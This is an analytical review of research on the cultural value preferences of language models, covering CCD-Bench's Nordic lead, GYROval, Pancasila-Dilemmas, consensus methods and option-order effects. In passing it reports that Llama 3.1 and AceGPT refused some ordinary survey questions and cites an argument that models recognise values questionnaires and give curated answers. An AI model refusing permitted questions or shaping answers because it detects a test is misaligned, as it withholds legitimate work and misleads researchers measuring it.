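All 17 models in CCD-Bench picked the Nordic answer more often than any other. The share ranged from 16.1 percent for Cohere's Command R to 30.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A model that picked at random would seldom exceed 11.3 percent.

Rahman and Salam chose the models that were most popular for non-technical tasks on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many developers. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025 and include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced them, but nobody seems to have published results from running the benchmark on the newer ones.

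### How large the lead is

Models chose the Nordic answer 20.2 percent of the time on average, about twice the chance rate, but most choices still went to other clusters. Even Claude Sonnet 4 chose one of the other nine answers 69 percent of the time.

Germanic answers came second on average with 12.4 percent, followed by Sub-Saharan African answers with 11.5 percent and Anglo answers with 11.3 percent. The Germanic and Sub-Saharan African clusters were each the second choice of seven models. The Anglo cluster was the second choice of three, all from OpenAI or Google.

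Rahman and Salam conclude that the models' preferences reflect a Western-centric worldview. This fits the Nordic and Germanic results, but if the models preferred the West in general, Anglo answers should also have come out well ahead of African ones, and they did not. Rahman and Salam suggest that models prefer the African answers because they combine collectivism with low power distance.

Models picked Eastern European answers least often, in an average of 5.6 percent of dilemmas, followed by answers from the Middle East and North Africa at 5.8 percent. No model picked either cluster more than 8.2 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked Eastern European answers in only 2.7 percent of dilemmas. Rahman and Salam think models neglect advice based on high power distance or strong in-group collectivism.

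The Nordic answer came first in all seven domains, but the least popular cluster changed with the topic:

| Domain | Nordic share | Least chosen cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 23.9% | Not reported |
| Science | 21.9% | Eastern Europe |
| Education | 21.2% | Middle East and North Africa |
| Wellness | 21.0% | Latin America |
| Work | 20.6% | Middle East and North Africa |
| Arts | 15.8% | Confucian Asia |
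| Lifestyle | 15.6% | Latin Europe |

Models chose the Nordic answer about 50% more often for family questions than for lifestyle questions. They chose Germanic answers more often than usual for questions about work, and Sub-Saharan African answers more often than usual for questions about wellness.

### Developers and countries

Rahman and Salam also report that models resemble others from the same developer more than others from the same country. When they grouped the models by selection shares, American models fell into both main groups. The two Chinese developers were also split, with DeepSeek in the group with Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, and Alibaba (Qwen) in the group with Google and OpenAI.

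The evidence that models from the same company have similar preferences is more mixed. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 have nearly identical shares, with a divergence of 0.0033, and Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 are also close, at 0.0103. But Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 are as close as the two Llamas, at 0.0032. Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 are much further apart, at 0.0398, which is within the range at which models from different companies join the same group.

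### The values cited in rationales

At least two of GLOBE's dimensions are cited in 87.9 percent of rationales, but the rate ranges from 68.6 percent for Llama 4 Maverick to 98.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The most common pair is future orientation and performance orientation, which appears in 6,732 rationales, or about a fifth of those that cite at least two dimensions.

The next most common pairs are humane orientation with in-group collectivism (15.3 percent) and institutional collectivism with performance orientation (14.4 percent). These values are easy to reconcile, so Rahman and Salam consider the pluralism limited. A rationale that fully addressed a conflict would include what the choice gives up. For example, a model might write that letting the eldest brother keep the accounts would avoid a quarrel but waste his sister's training.

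Assertiveness appears in 5.2 percent of rationales but makes up only 2.6 percent of the dimensions cited in pairs, because the denominators differ. If 100 rationales each cite two dimensions and five cite assertiveness, it appears in 5 percent of the rationales but makes up only 5 of the 200 citations, or 2.5 percent.

In-group collectivism drops from 38.2 percent on the first measure to 13.5 percent on the second, while performance orientation drops less, from 37.1 to 16.2 percent. The second measure excludes rationales that cite only one dimension, so models probably cited in-group collectivism alone more often than they cited performance orientation alone.

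In-group collectivism is the most frequently cited dimension, although GLOBE's Nordic societies score low on it in practice. These findings are compatible because the rationales cover all choices, and about 80 percent of those were not Nordic. Even if no rationale for a Nordic answer mentioned in-group collectivism, the total would reach 38.2 percent if 48 percent (0.382 / 0.798) of the other rationales did.

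Citing a dimension also doesn't show which end of it a model favours. "This keeps the family close" and "this frees her from family pressure" both concern in-group collectivism but support opposite answers. The topic of the question matters too.

Rahman and Salam could largely resolve the puzzle by reporting the rationales separately for each chosen cluster. If in-group collectivism were as common in rationales for Nordic answers as in rationales for other answers, the rationales would probably reflect the topics of the questions more than the values behind the choices.

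The paper's interpretation of power distance shows how easily a rationale can fit any choice. It describes Nordic answers as highly egalitarian. Yet Anthropic's models often cite power distance (Claude 3 Sonnet does so in 48.6 percent of its rationales), and the paper links this to a Nordic preference for solutions that are still hierarchical.

### Results from other tests

In CDEval, Wang and colleagues tested 17 models from 2023 and found that most leaned towards low power distance, cooperation and care, long-term planning, and indulgence. Scores for individualism and uncertainty avoidance were mostly near the middle. GPT-4 chose the answer reflecting high power distance 24 percent of the time, while China's Baichuan2-13B chose it 54 percent of the time.

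Low power distance is consistent with a preference for Nordic answers, although Hofstede also scores the Nordic countries as quite individualist. The agreement between the two benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems, because CCD-Bench took its questions from CDEval. If those questions favour egalitarian advice, both benchmarks will show the same preference.

GYROval uses new questions and more recent models. All 20 models chose the secular or emancipative answer more than half the time overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so most often and ranked first or second on both axes in each of the four roles. Perplexity's Sonar Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 stayed in the bottom quarter on the emancipative axis. Didenko and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the middle of the ranking, where some models moved 9 to 14 places from one role to another.

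In both benchmarks, Anthropic's models are at one extreme, and the developer's country poorly predicts which answers a model prefers. YandexGPT, a Russian model, picked the second answer 67 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for GPT-5. The second answer is usually the secular or emancipative one. Results by topic differ between the benchmarks. Science has the second-highest share of Nordic answers in CCD-Bench but the lowest share of secular and emancipative answers in GYROval.

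Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, used survey questions instead of dilemmas. They asked 12 models ten questions from the Integrated Values Surveys, on subjects such as trust, national pride and abortion, and placed ten of the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map beside 88 countries. The other two could not be placed because Llama 3.1 refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride.

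The other ten models, including four from China, all landed in the self-expressive half of the map. They varied much more on the other axis, where four of the ten were on the traditional side, so the group doesn't look especially Nordic. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the United States as strongly self-expressive but more religious and nationalist than other industrial democracies, which fits some of these models better.

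Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that such positions can show which culture a particular model resembles. They repeated the questions with different random seeds and with 30 versions of the instructions, which varied in tone and in how they described the respondent. For each model and question, they then calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

where σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers across repeated runs, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the versions of the instructions, and σ_culture is the standard deviation between the average answers of different models. If the ratio is above 1, a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another.

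The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable combinations of model and question. It exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o but on only one for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A warmer or more combative tone could move a model up to 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 25 of 29 rewordings, although the standard deviation was only 1.2 points on a ten-point scale.

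These results are a good reason not to call one model Swedish and another Canadian. They cast less doubt on the finding that models lean the same way, because the ratio compares noise only with differences between models. If every model answers between 7 and 9 on a question where the average country scores 5, the models differ little from each other and the ratio may well be above 1, but they all score clearly higher than the average country.

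*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) argues that models can recognise a values questionnaire and give a curated answer, and it uses personal dilemmas to avoid this. GYROval found a lean in a similar direction with everyday scenarios, so recognising the questionnaire probably doesn't fully explain the lean.

Evidence on the newest models is scarce. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) had Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 place 40 named countries on the same map, but this tests their knowledge of those countries rather than their default choices.

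### Why Nordic answers might lead

Four explanations seem plausible, and more than one may be correct. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The training text contains more support for Nordic-style advice | A base model, which has only learned to predict text, already favours Nordic answers |
| Later training on example replies and people's preferences creates the lean | The base model has little or no lean, and the finished model has more |
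| An assistant learns to recommend discussion and consent | Other clusters' answers gain if they include consultation, and the lead shrinks when the model isn't giving advice |
| The Nordic answers are better written | The lead shrinks when all ten answers are equally clear and practical |

The first explanation has some support from Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*. They asked ten American and Chinese models to answer Hofstede's questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries. They divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' error for that country, so that models would not get credit for giving average answers everywhere. The United States scored highest at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13, while China scored 0.87. Countries with more web content in their main language tended to score higher.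 The Chinese models also matched the United States better than they matched China.

This suggests that models learn most about the cultures that produce the most text. However, the study tested how well models portray named countries, none of them Nordic. If models favoured the cultures with the most text, Anglo answers should rank first in CCD-Bench, but they rank fourth. Sub-Saharan African answers should also rank low, but they don't. This explanation fits the results better if English-language text often praises equality and consultation, even where people don't practise them.

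Nguyen and Ahmad dispute the training-text explanation because the Chinese models were self-expressive and AceGPT, which was trained on Arabic text, did not move towards Arab countries. Neither case is conclusive, because AceGPT had no valid position on the map and a Chinese model may still have learned from a lot of English text. All the questions were also in English.

The best test of the second explanation is to compare a model before and after its later training. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by David Rozado in which chat models leaned to the political left while their base versions stayed fairly neutral. However, base models follow instructions less reliably, and a model that answers nearly at random can also look neutral.

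Later training also affects models differently. *Whose Norms?* found that it made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more likely to put personal preferences before cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norms. Models from all four families preferred Nordic answers in CCD-Bench, so a general shift towards personal choice can't easily explain that preference.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on topics such as immigration and abortion during two stages of later training. In these stages, developers usually train a model first to imitate example replies and then to favour replies that people prefer. The first stage shaped the models' stances more than the second, often very early on. Training one Llama model on a collection of real chatbot conversations made it much more neutral on immigration,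 while training it on a collection of artificial instructions made it more supportive.

The second stage usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected replies expressed nearly the same values. It had a larger effect when Bhatia and colleagues made the two replies express different values. The Nordic lead may therefore depend more on the example replies than on people's preferences.

Even a modest imbalance in the training examples could affect which answers a model prefers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three small base models on American survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, tend to answer differently. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. When the models answered directly, their preference for the majority group was stronger than that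 group's share of the training data. The preference also carried over, more weakly, to questions not covered in training.

Letting the models reason before answering reduced this amplification. Rahman and Salam left out reasoning models, so the Nordic lead might be smaller in those models, although training could still have given them the same preferences.

Liu and colleagues also trained small models on the output of larger ones. The small models picked up the larger ones' preferences, even though the training tasks included no explicit opinion questions. Developers often train models on other models' output, which could help explain why companies in different countries produce models that lean the same way.

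The third explanation is that models that have learned to be helpful, polite assistants may prefer answers that recommend talking things over, rather than Nordic culture as such. Answers based on Nordic scores may recommend this more often than others. This fits the smaller Nordic lead for arts and lifestyle, where many questions concern personal taste and there is nobody to consult. It could also explain the popularity of Sub-Saharan African answers, if these often involve the community in a decision.

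The results from GYROval give less support to the idea that models lean this way out of a habit of giving considerate advice. Models chose the secular or emancipative answer 67 percent of the time when giving advice and 80 percent of the time when judging somebody else's behaviour. If the habit caused the lean, the lean should probably be strongest when models give advice.

The fourth explanation, that o3 happened to write better advice for the Nordic cluster, would explain why models from so many developers agree. It can't explain the results of GYROval or of Nguyen and Ahmad, since neither test used o3's answers. But those tests found a preference for self-expression or emancipation, which is broader than a preference for Nordic advice. Some of the Nordic lead could therefore come from the models' preferences and some from o3's wording.

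Researchers could separate these effects by giving the same dilemmas to the base and finished versions of several models, once with the original answers and once with answers rewritten to be equally practical. A lead that appeared only in the finished models would suggest that later training caused it, while a lead that disappeared after the rewriting would suggest that the wording did. They could also add consultation to half of the rewritten answers in every cluster to test whether models favor answers that include it.

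### "Bias" or "cultural trend"

Rahman and Salam state in their introduction that they prefer "cultural trend" to "bias" because a pattern in the choices does not necessarily cause harm. However, they report "clear biases" in their abstract and describe a "clear cultural bias" in their discussion, before returning to "trend" in their conclusion.

Both terms are defensible. In statistics, a bias is a systematic departure from a reference value, and 20 percent departs from the 10 percent expected by chance. But 10 percent may not be a fair share. If each cluster's share matched its population, Nordic answers would get less than 1 percent, and Southern and Confucian Asia would get the largest shares.

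In everyday language, "bias" also implies unfairness, which CCD-Bench did not measure. "Trend" avoids that implication but may make the pattern sound harmless, which the study did not establish either. Rahman and Salam warn that advice based on consensus may seem naive or disrespectful where people expect hierarchy. This is plausible, but they did not ask any users. To learn whether the pattern is harmful, researchers would have to ask people in places such as Cairo or Warsaw whether they could use the advice and what happened when they followed it.

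## How models compare with people who answered the same dilemmas

Models pick the Nordic answers in CCD-Bench about 20 percent of the time. Rahman and Salam report no human choices, so we don't know how often people would pick those answers. GYROval has no human answers either, so Didenko and colleagues limit their claims to how stable the ranking of models is and don't compare the models with any population.

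Suppose that researchers gave CCD-Bench to people in all ten clusters. The models' 20 percent could then mean quite different things:

| How people choose | What it would mean for the models |
|---|---|
| People everywhere pick the Nordic answer about 20 percent of the time | Models choose much as people do, and the "Nordic" answers appeal equally to everyone |
| People in Nordic countries pick it 40 percent of the time, and people elsewhere 7 percent | Models lean towards advice that Nordic people favour |
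| People everywhere pick it 10 percent of the time | Models have a preference that people don't share, and the label doesn't describe Nordic people |

With 500 choices from each cluster, the margin of error on a 20 percent share would be about 3.5 percentage points, or somewhat more if each person answered several dilemmas. That would be precise enough to tell these cases apart.

GYROval also lacks human answers to its dilemmas. A model that picks the emancipative answer 70 percent of the time could be more emancipative than people in Cairo and less so than people in Stockholm. It could also be less emancipative than both, because the wording of the options might lead people in both cities to pick that answer 80 percent of the time.

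### The choices of 185 Indonesians

Pancasila-Dilemmas includes human answers to its 1,834 questions, which GPT-4o wrote from news articles. Supryadi and colleagues divided the questions into 37 sets of about 50 and had five people answer each set, for a total of 185 people. They were aged 18 to 64 and had 11 kinds of occupation. Because the same five people answered a whole set, one unusual group could affect the answers to about 50 questions.

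The respondents often disagreed. Supryadi and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the proportion of pairs of respondents who chose the same answer, and Pₑ is the proportion that would do so by chance. Kappa is 0 if people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.168 for questions about national unity to 0.194 for questions about humanity.

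The researchers then gave the questions to 50 models, which had to reply with a single letter. They used one prompt with only the question and its answer choices, and another that named Pancasila. The results here are for the first prompt unless stated otherwise.

Each model received two scores. The match score is the share of the five respondents who chose the same answer as the model. The majority score is 1 if the model picked the most popular answer and 0 if it did not. In a tie, any of the most popular answers counts. Suppose that five people answer the question about the mayor and the street vendors:

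| Answer | Votes | Match score | Majority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a market nearby | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Allow trading only in the evening | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Enforce the ban | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Let the vendors stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest averages, with a match score of 0.515 and a majority score of 0.732. Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open model, came close with 0.513 and 0.728. Random guessing would give an average match score of 0.25. Qwen 3.5 0.8B scored only 0.012, almost certainly because most of its replies contained no usable letter.

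Larger models generally matched Indonesians' answers more closely. Among the Qwen3 base models, the match score rose from 0.374 for the smallest to 0.482 for the largest. Later training raised the largest model's score only slightly, to 0.494, so most of its agreement with Indonesians seems to come from the text it first learned from. Later training made a bigger difference to Gemma 2 9B, raising its score from 0.426 to 0.484.

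Sahabat-AI, a version of Gemma 2 9B with further training on Indonesian text, scored 0.490. That is 0.006 higher than the ordinary finished model, a difference too small to rule out chance without comparing the two models question by question.

### Is a score of 0.50 low?

Supryadi and colleagues conclude that the models fall significantly short of capturing Indonesian values. They write in the abstract that every model scored below 0.50 on the match score and below 0.72 on the majority score. But in their results table, 19 of the 50 models exceed 0.50 and seven exceed 0.72.

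A model cannot get a match score of 1 when the respondents disagree. A model that always picked the most popular answer would score 0.616, which Supryadi and colleagues use as their human baseline. GPT-5.4's score is 84 percent of that baseline.

Even 0.616 is too demanding, because reaching it requires predicting how these particular five people voted. If all the respondents had chosen at random, the most popular answer would still have received 49.6 percent of the votes on average. No model could have predicted which answer that would be, so every model would have scored about 0.25.

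A fairer comparison is how often the respondents agree with one another. If people use the four options equally, two of them will agree by chance 25 percent of the time. The average kappa across all the questions is about 0.187, so the actual rate of agreement is

P = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.187 = 0.39

One respondent, scored like a model against the other four, would therefore average about 0.39. With the plain prompt, 44 of the 50 models did better than that.

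The estimate of 0.39 assumes that people choose each option equally often. If they favour some letters, agreement by chance is more common and the true figure is higher, but the baseline of 0.616 means it can't exceed 0.488. Agreement between pairs would reach that maximum if respondents were unanimous on 36 percent of the questions and split two, two and one on the rest. Twenty-seven models score above 0.488.

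A model can agree with Indonesians more than they agree with one another. In the mayor's question, five people form ten pairs, and only the three pairs among those who want a new market agree. A model that picks the market agrees with three of the five people. Its agreement is higher because it picked a popular answer while some respondents hold minority views, not because it is more Indonesian than they are.

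To see how good the best models are, imagine that on every question 55 percent of Indonesians favour one answer, 25 percent another, and 10 percent each of the other two. This imaginary population closely resembles the real respondents:

| | Imaginary population | Pancasila-Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| How often two people agree | 0.385 | About 0.39 |
| Average share of the most popular answer among five people | 0.61 | 0.616 |

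A model that always knew which answer was most popular in the country, but not which five people would take part, would have a match score of 0.55 and a majority score of 0.82. GPT-5.4's scores, 0.515 and 0.732, are not much lower. The 0.55 and 0.82 are rough estimates of the best possible scores, because opinion is more divided on some real questions than on others.

The results don't show that the models have learned specifically Indonesian values either, because nobody from other countries answered the questions. If Swedes or Brazilians also had a match score of about 0.50, the models might just be choosing answers that appeal to people in many places.

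Disagreement among the respondents also affects the results for each principle. Supryadi and colleagues report that models do worst on unity and religion. Respondents agreed least about unity, so we should expect lower scores there. They agreed about religion roughly as much as about the other subjects, but only 92 questions cover it, so a model's average has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

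In a second experiment, Supryadi and colleagues removed the four answers and had models write their own, using the prompt that named Pancasila. GPT-4o mini then sorted the replies by their style of handling conflict. Most models proposed a collaborative solution, often in more than 75 percent of their replies, while people's choices were spread more evenly over the five styles. This suggests that models too often propose solutions meant to please everyone, but the difference may also come from the format. The human figures appear to come from the multiple-choice questions, where a respondent could choose to work out a solution with the vendors only if that was one of the four answers, whereas a model could always propose it.

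### Finding out whether a shared answer exists

Comparing a model with a country's consensus makes sense only if the country has one. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, test whether it does with cultural consensus theory, a method anthropologists developed to estimate a group's shared answers without an answer key.

The method starts by measuring how closely each pair of respondents' answers correlate. It then finds the single pattern that accounts for as much of this agreement as possible. If that pattern accounts for a large share of it, the group has a strong consensus. Each person gets a "competence" score for how closely they follow the pattern, and people with higher scores count for more in the group's answer:

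consensus answer = Σ (competence × answer) / Σ competence

For example, suppose three people with competence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 answer a question with 4, 4 and 1. The ordinary average is 3, but the consensus answer is (3.6 + 3.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 3.55, which rounds to 4.

The word "competence" is misleading when applied to values. A person who knows what the neighbours think but disagrees gets a low score and has less influence on the result. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that a high score means closeness to the majority pattern, not better cultural knowledge.

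The researchers applied the method to 146 questions from the World Values Survey in ten countries. Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States are ethnically diverse, while Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands are less so. Ten models, including GPT-4o, answered in the role of a person from each country, using six versions of the prompt, which produced 60 sets of answers per country.

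For each subject, the researchers calculated how often the models' consensus answer matched the human one. They also subtracted the strength of the human consensus from the strength of the models' consensus, so a positive number means that the models agreed with one another more than people did. These are the results for four of the 12 subjects:

| Subject | Matching answers in diverse countries | Difference in strength | Matching answers in less diverse countries | Difference in strength |
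|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | +0.17 | 80% | +0.18 |
| Corruption | 80% | +0.23 | 88% | +0.12 |
| Science and technology | 36% | +0.20 | 48% | +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | −0.03 | 36% | −0.31 |

On religion and corruption, the models usually matched the consensus among people but overstated its strength. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another on answers that people often didn't give. A user might mistake either kind of agreement for evidence that everyone in a country thinks alike.

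The well-being result is weak evidence about values, because the sample questions concern experiences, such as how often a family has gone without food or medicine. The excess agreement on other subjects is partly due to the choice of models. Five of the ten are versions of Qwen, and each model contributed six sets of answers, so the 60 sets are much more closely related than answers from 60 strangers would be.

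For dilemmas, the method could be most useful as a preliminary check on whether people share a view. If a single pattern explained most of the agreement among Indonesians, a model that departed from it would be giving answers that differ from a shared view. If no single pattern explained most of the agreement, the most popular answer would be only the largest of several minority views, and a model that chose a different one would not clearly be wrong.

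### Which members of a culture?

Even where a consensus exists, it depends on who takes part and what researchers ask them. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Re³Culture, a collection of answers from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The researchers selected over 150 people per country for their long experience of the culture and for a spread of ages, regions and ethnic groups.

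Participants first completed questionnaires based on Schwartz's and Hofstede's frameworks. They then chose realistic questions that they considered important and distinctive in their culture. For each question, they ranked the values that mattered, wrote an answer and listed responses that would be inappropriate. They did this once for what they personally thought and once for what they believed their community expected. The collection includes answers to more than 6,000 questions.

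On the Schwartz questionnaire, demographic groups within a culture differed almost as much as cultures differed from each other, by an average of 0.306 compared with 0.354. Some of the difference within cultures is probably noise, because the demographic groups are smaller. But Yao and colleagues also found that a single demographic group represented its culture less well than a random selection of participants did. A benchmark whose respondents were mostly young graduates in Seoul could therefore represent South Korea poorly.

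People's own values also differed from the ones they attributed to their community, and which a model should follow depends on the task. Someone asking how to request leave from a boss needs to know what the boss is likely to expect, even if most employees privately find the custom tiresome. Someone deciding whether to move abroad has more reason to start from their own values. Supryadi and colleagues' respondents chose what they would do themselves, so their answers are a better guide for the second kind of advice than the first.

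When Yao and colleagues had models simulate members of the four cultures, their answers were usually closer to what people believed their community expected than to what they personally valued. The answers were also closer to the views of adults under 45 than to older people's, and in Singapore they matched the Chinese, Indian and Malay participants better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. Adding demographic details to the prompt helped, but the simulated people still varied less than the real ones. Researchers therefore can't fill the gap in CCD-Bench by having a model simulate respondents from the ten clusters.

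A values questionnaire can't easily replace human answers to the dilemmas. Yao and colleagues used each participant's questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would put first in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A language model had sorted the values participants named into Schwartz's categories, and its mistakes may have lowered the figure. Still, priorities clearly changed with the subject. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and justice, but gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity in those about personal life choices.

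Human choices need interpretation too. In one case, a participant from Singapore and another from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first was concerned with accuracy, and the second with public safety and social order. A multiple-choice test would record the same answer for both.

People may also choose an answer for reasons unrelated to values. Yao and colleagues analysed the explanations people gave in an earlier project for preferring one chatbot reply to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4 percent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the reply's values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness. If people also preferred the Nordic answers in CCD-Bench, researchers would still have to find out whether they liked the values or the quality of the advice.

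### Should a model reproduce disagreement?

The match score favours a model that always sides with the majority, although Supryadi and colleagues describe it as a measure of alignment with the whole range of human choices. In the imaginary population where opinion splits 55, 25, 10 and 10 percent, such a model scores 0.55. A model that gave the four answers in those proportions would score only 0.385, even though it would represent the population perfectly. To reward this second model, researchers would have to collect many answers to each question and compare the distribution of the model's answers with that of people's answers, as WorldValuesBench does for survey questions.

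Whether a model should represent the population in this way depends on its use. A city government that uses a model to predict how residents will react to a ban on street trading needs to know the minority views as well as the majority view. But a mayor who wants advice gains nothing from a model that recommends the least popular option one time in ten just because a tenth of residents favour it.

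Always giving the majority's answer isn't a good solution either, since a small difference in popularity would then determine the advice everyone receives. Rahman and Salam suggest that models should present several options and explain the values behind each, so users can choose what suits their circumstances. The mayor could learn that most people want a new market, that some would rather limit trading to the evening, and what the vendors would lose under each plan. A model can't get credit for such a reply on any of these tests, because it has to pick one answer.

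## How option order, role, format and language change the results

To test a model, researchers have to decide in what order to list the answers, what role to give the model, how it should reply and which language to use. Some of these decisions change the results a great deal, though ideally none would, because none of them changes what a culture values.

Changing the option order, role, format or language can affect levels, rankings or both. Suppose every model picks the emancipative answer ten percentage points more often in Russian than in English. The levels change, but the ranking of the models stays the same. If only half the models shift, the ranking may change too.

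### The order of the answers

Language models often favour an answer because of its position in the list or its letter. Didenko and colleagues describe an earlier test of two very old models on 1,000 questions, with the correct answers balanced across four letters. LLaMA-30B picked A 34.6 percent of the time and D only 15.8 percent, while GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred C. Removing the letters eliminated most of GPT-3.5's unevenness, so the letters seem to have mattered more than the positions. Telling the models that the order was random did not solve the problem.

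To keep such habits from favouring one culture, Rahman and Salam ordered the answers in CCD-Bench with a Latin square. This is a table in which every item appears once in each row and once in each column. Here is a small one for four answers:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Nordic | Anglo | Eastern European | Confucian Asian |
| Order 2 | Anglo | Confucian Asian | Nordic | Eastern European |
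| Order 3 | Confucian Asian | Eastern European | Anglo | Nordic |
| Order 4 | Eastern European | Nordic | Confucian Asian | Anglo |

If researchers use each order for a quarter of the dilemmas, a model that always picks the first answer will pick each culture's answer 25 percent of the time. This square also places each answer directly before every other answer in exactly one order. For example, the Nordic answer comes directly before the Anglo one only in order 1. This helps if an answer looks better when it follows a weak one.

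The CCD-Bench version has ten orders of ten answers, with a separate square for each of the seven domains. Rahman and Salam check the result with a balance score:

balance = 100 × (1 − Δ / 18Q)

Q is the number of dilemmas. Δ is the sum, over all clusters and positions, of the gap between how often a cluster's answer appeared in a position and Q/10, the count under perfect balance. The score is 100 percent for perfect balance and 0 if each cluster's answer always appears in the same position. CCD-Bench scores about 99.8 percent, which means each cluster's answer appeared in each position about 218 times, with an average error of less than one.

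The models still favoured answers listed first. Confucian Asian answers received 15.6 percent of their selections when listed first, and Eastern European answers 15.5 percent, compared with the 10 percent expected if position made no difference. Nordic answers were the exception, receiving slightly more of their selections in fourth place (12.7 percent) than in first (11.4 percent).

Models picked the Eastern European answer about 8.7 percent of the time when it came first, but only 3.6 percent of the time when it came eighth. They picked the Nordic answer about 23 percent of the time when it came first. Being listed first rather than eighth therefore more than doubled how often models picked the Eastern European answer, but that increase of about 5 percentage points was much smaller than the gap of about 14 points between the two answers when each came first.

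Compared with an average position, being listed first brought both clusters a similar number of extra choices, roughly 115 for Eastern European answers and roughly 105 for Nordic ones. The Eastern European percentage looks more distorted mainly because those answers were chosen only 2,086 times in total, compared with about 7,470 times for the Nordic ones.

A Latin square spreads the position effect evenly over the clusters but doesn't remove it, so every selection share is pulled towards 10 percent. Suppose that models ignored the content of one dilemma in ten and picked the first answer. Each cluster would get one percentage point from those dilemmas. In the other dilemmas, the Nordic share would be 21.3 percent instead of the observed 20.2 percent, and the Eastern European share would be 5.1 percent instead of 5.6 percent. Position effects therefore probably make the models look slightly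 more even-handed than they are.

The balance also applies only to totals. Each model saw each dilemma in only one order, so nobody knows how many of its choices would have changed in a different order.

### Showing both orders, or only one

When a question has two possible answers, researchers can test the effect of order by asking it twice with the answers swapped. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) did this while comparing models' ratings, choices and free answers. It used 5,144 situations from four existing collections and 35 configurations of open-weight models. Eighteen configurations gave enough valid replies in all four collections to test for order, and order significantly affected the choices in all 18.

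Chetvergov and colleagues measure the effect as the share of choices for A minus one half. It ranged from −0.114 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which picked A about 39 percent of the time, to +0.157 for Ministral 8B, which picked A about 66 percent of the time. Ten configurations picked A more often and eight picked B more often.

These numbers imply a minimum rate of inconsistency. A model that judges only the content will pick A in one order and B in the other, so A gets exactly half of its choices. A can get more than half only if the model sometimes picks A in both orders. Ministral 8B must have done so in at least 2 × 0.157, or 31 percent, of the pairs. The true rate of inconsistency could be higher, because any pairs in which it picked B both times would offset some of those in which it picked A both times.

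Chetvergov and colleagues treat a preference as stable only if it stays the same when the order of the options is swapped. When they test whether models prefer their own earlier answers, they score a choice that changes with the order as zero and include it in the average. Excluding these cases would make the remaining preferences look firmer than they are.

GYROval, by contrast, uses a fixed order, and the secular or emancipative answer comes second in 91.5 percent of the items where an automated check could identify it. Didenko and colleagues first ran a pilot with both orders and found no substantial effect, but their records do not include the number of items or the models tested, so the pilot may have missed a modest effect.

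Even a weak habit could matter with such a one-sided arrangement. Take two models that would both pick the secular or emancipative answer 60 percent of the time if they considered only the content. In one dilemma out of ten, the first model automatically picks the second answer, and the other model automatically picks the first. If the 91.5 percent holds for the whole benchmark, their scores will be

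0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.915 = 0.63

0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.085 = 0.55

The eight-point difference between the two models comes from option order, not values, yet it is more than a quarter of the gap between the highest and lowest scores in GYROval. If each model had seen both orders equally often, both would have scored 0.59.

STONIC also tested A-vibe, one of the GYROval models, and it picked option A 51.8 percent of the time. This suggests that A-vibe has little bias toward either option, but the results for Ministral and Llama show that other models can be much more biased.

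Repeated runs nearly always gave the same reply, so splitting them evenly between the two answer orders, instead of using one fixed order, would have provided more information without adding runs. The planned repeat with both orders would allow two checks that need no answer key: each position should receive half of all choices, and few individual choices should change when the answers swap.

### Acting, advising and judging

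Of the four conditions that Didenko and colleagues varied systematically (role, topic, language and temperature), role had the largest effect. The average pole share of the 20 models was:

| Role | Share of secular or emancipative choices |
|---|---|
| Acting as an agent | 0.573 |
| Choosing on a person's behalf | 0.619 |
| Advising someone | 0.669 |
| Judging another person's behaviour | 0.797 |

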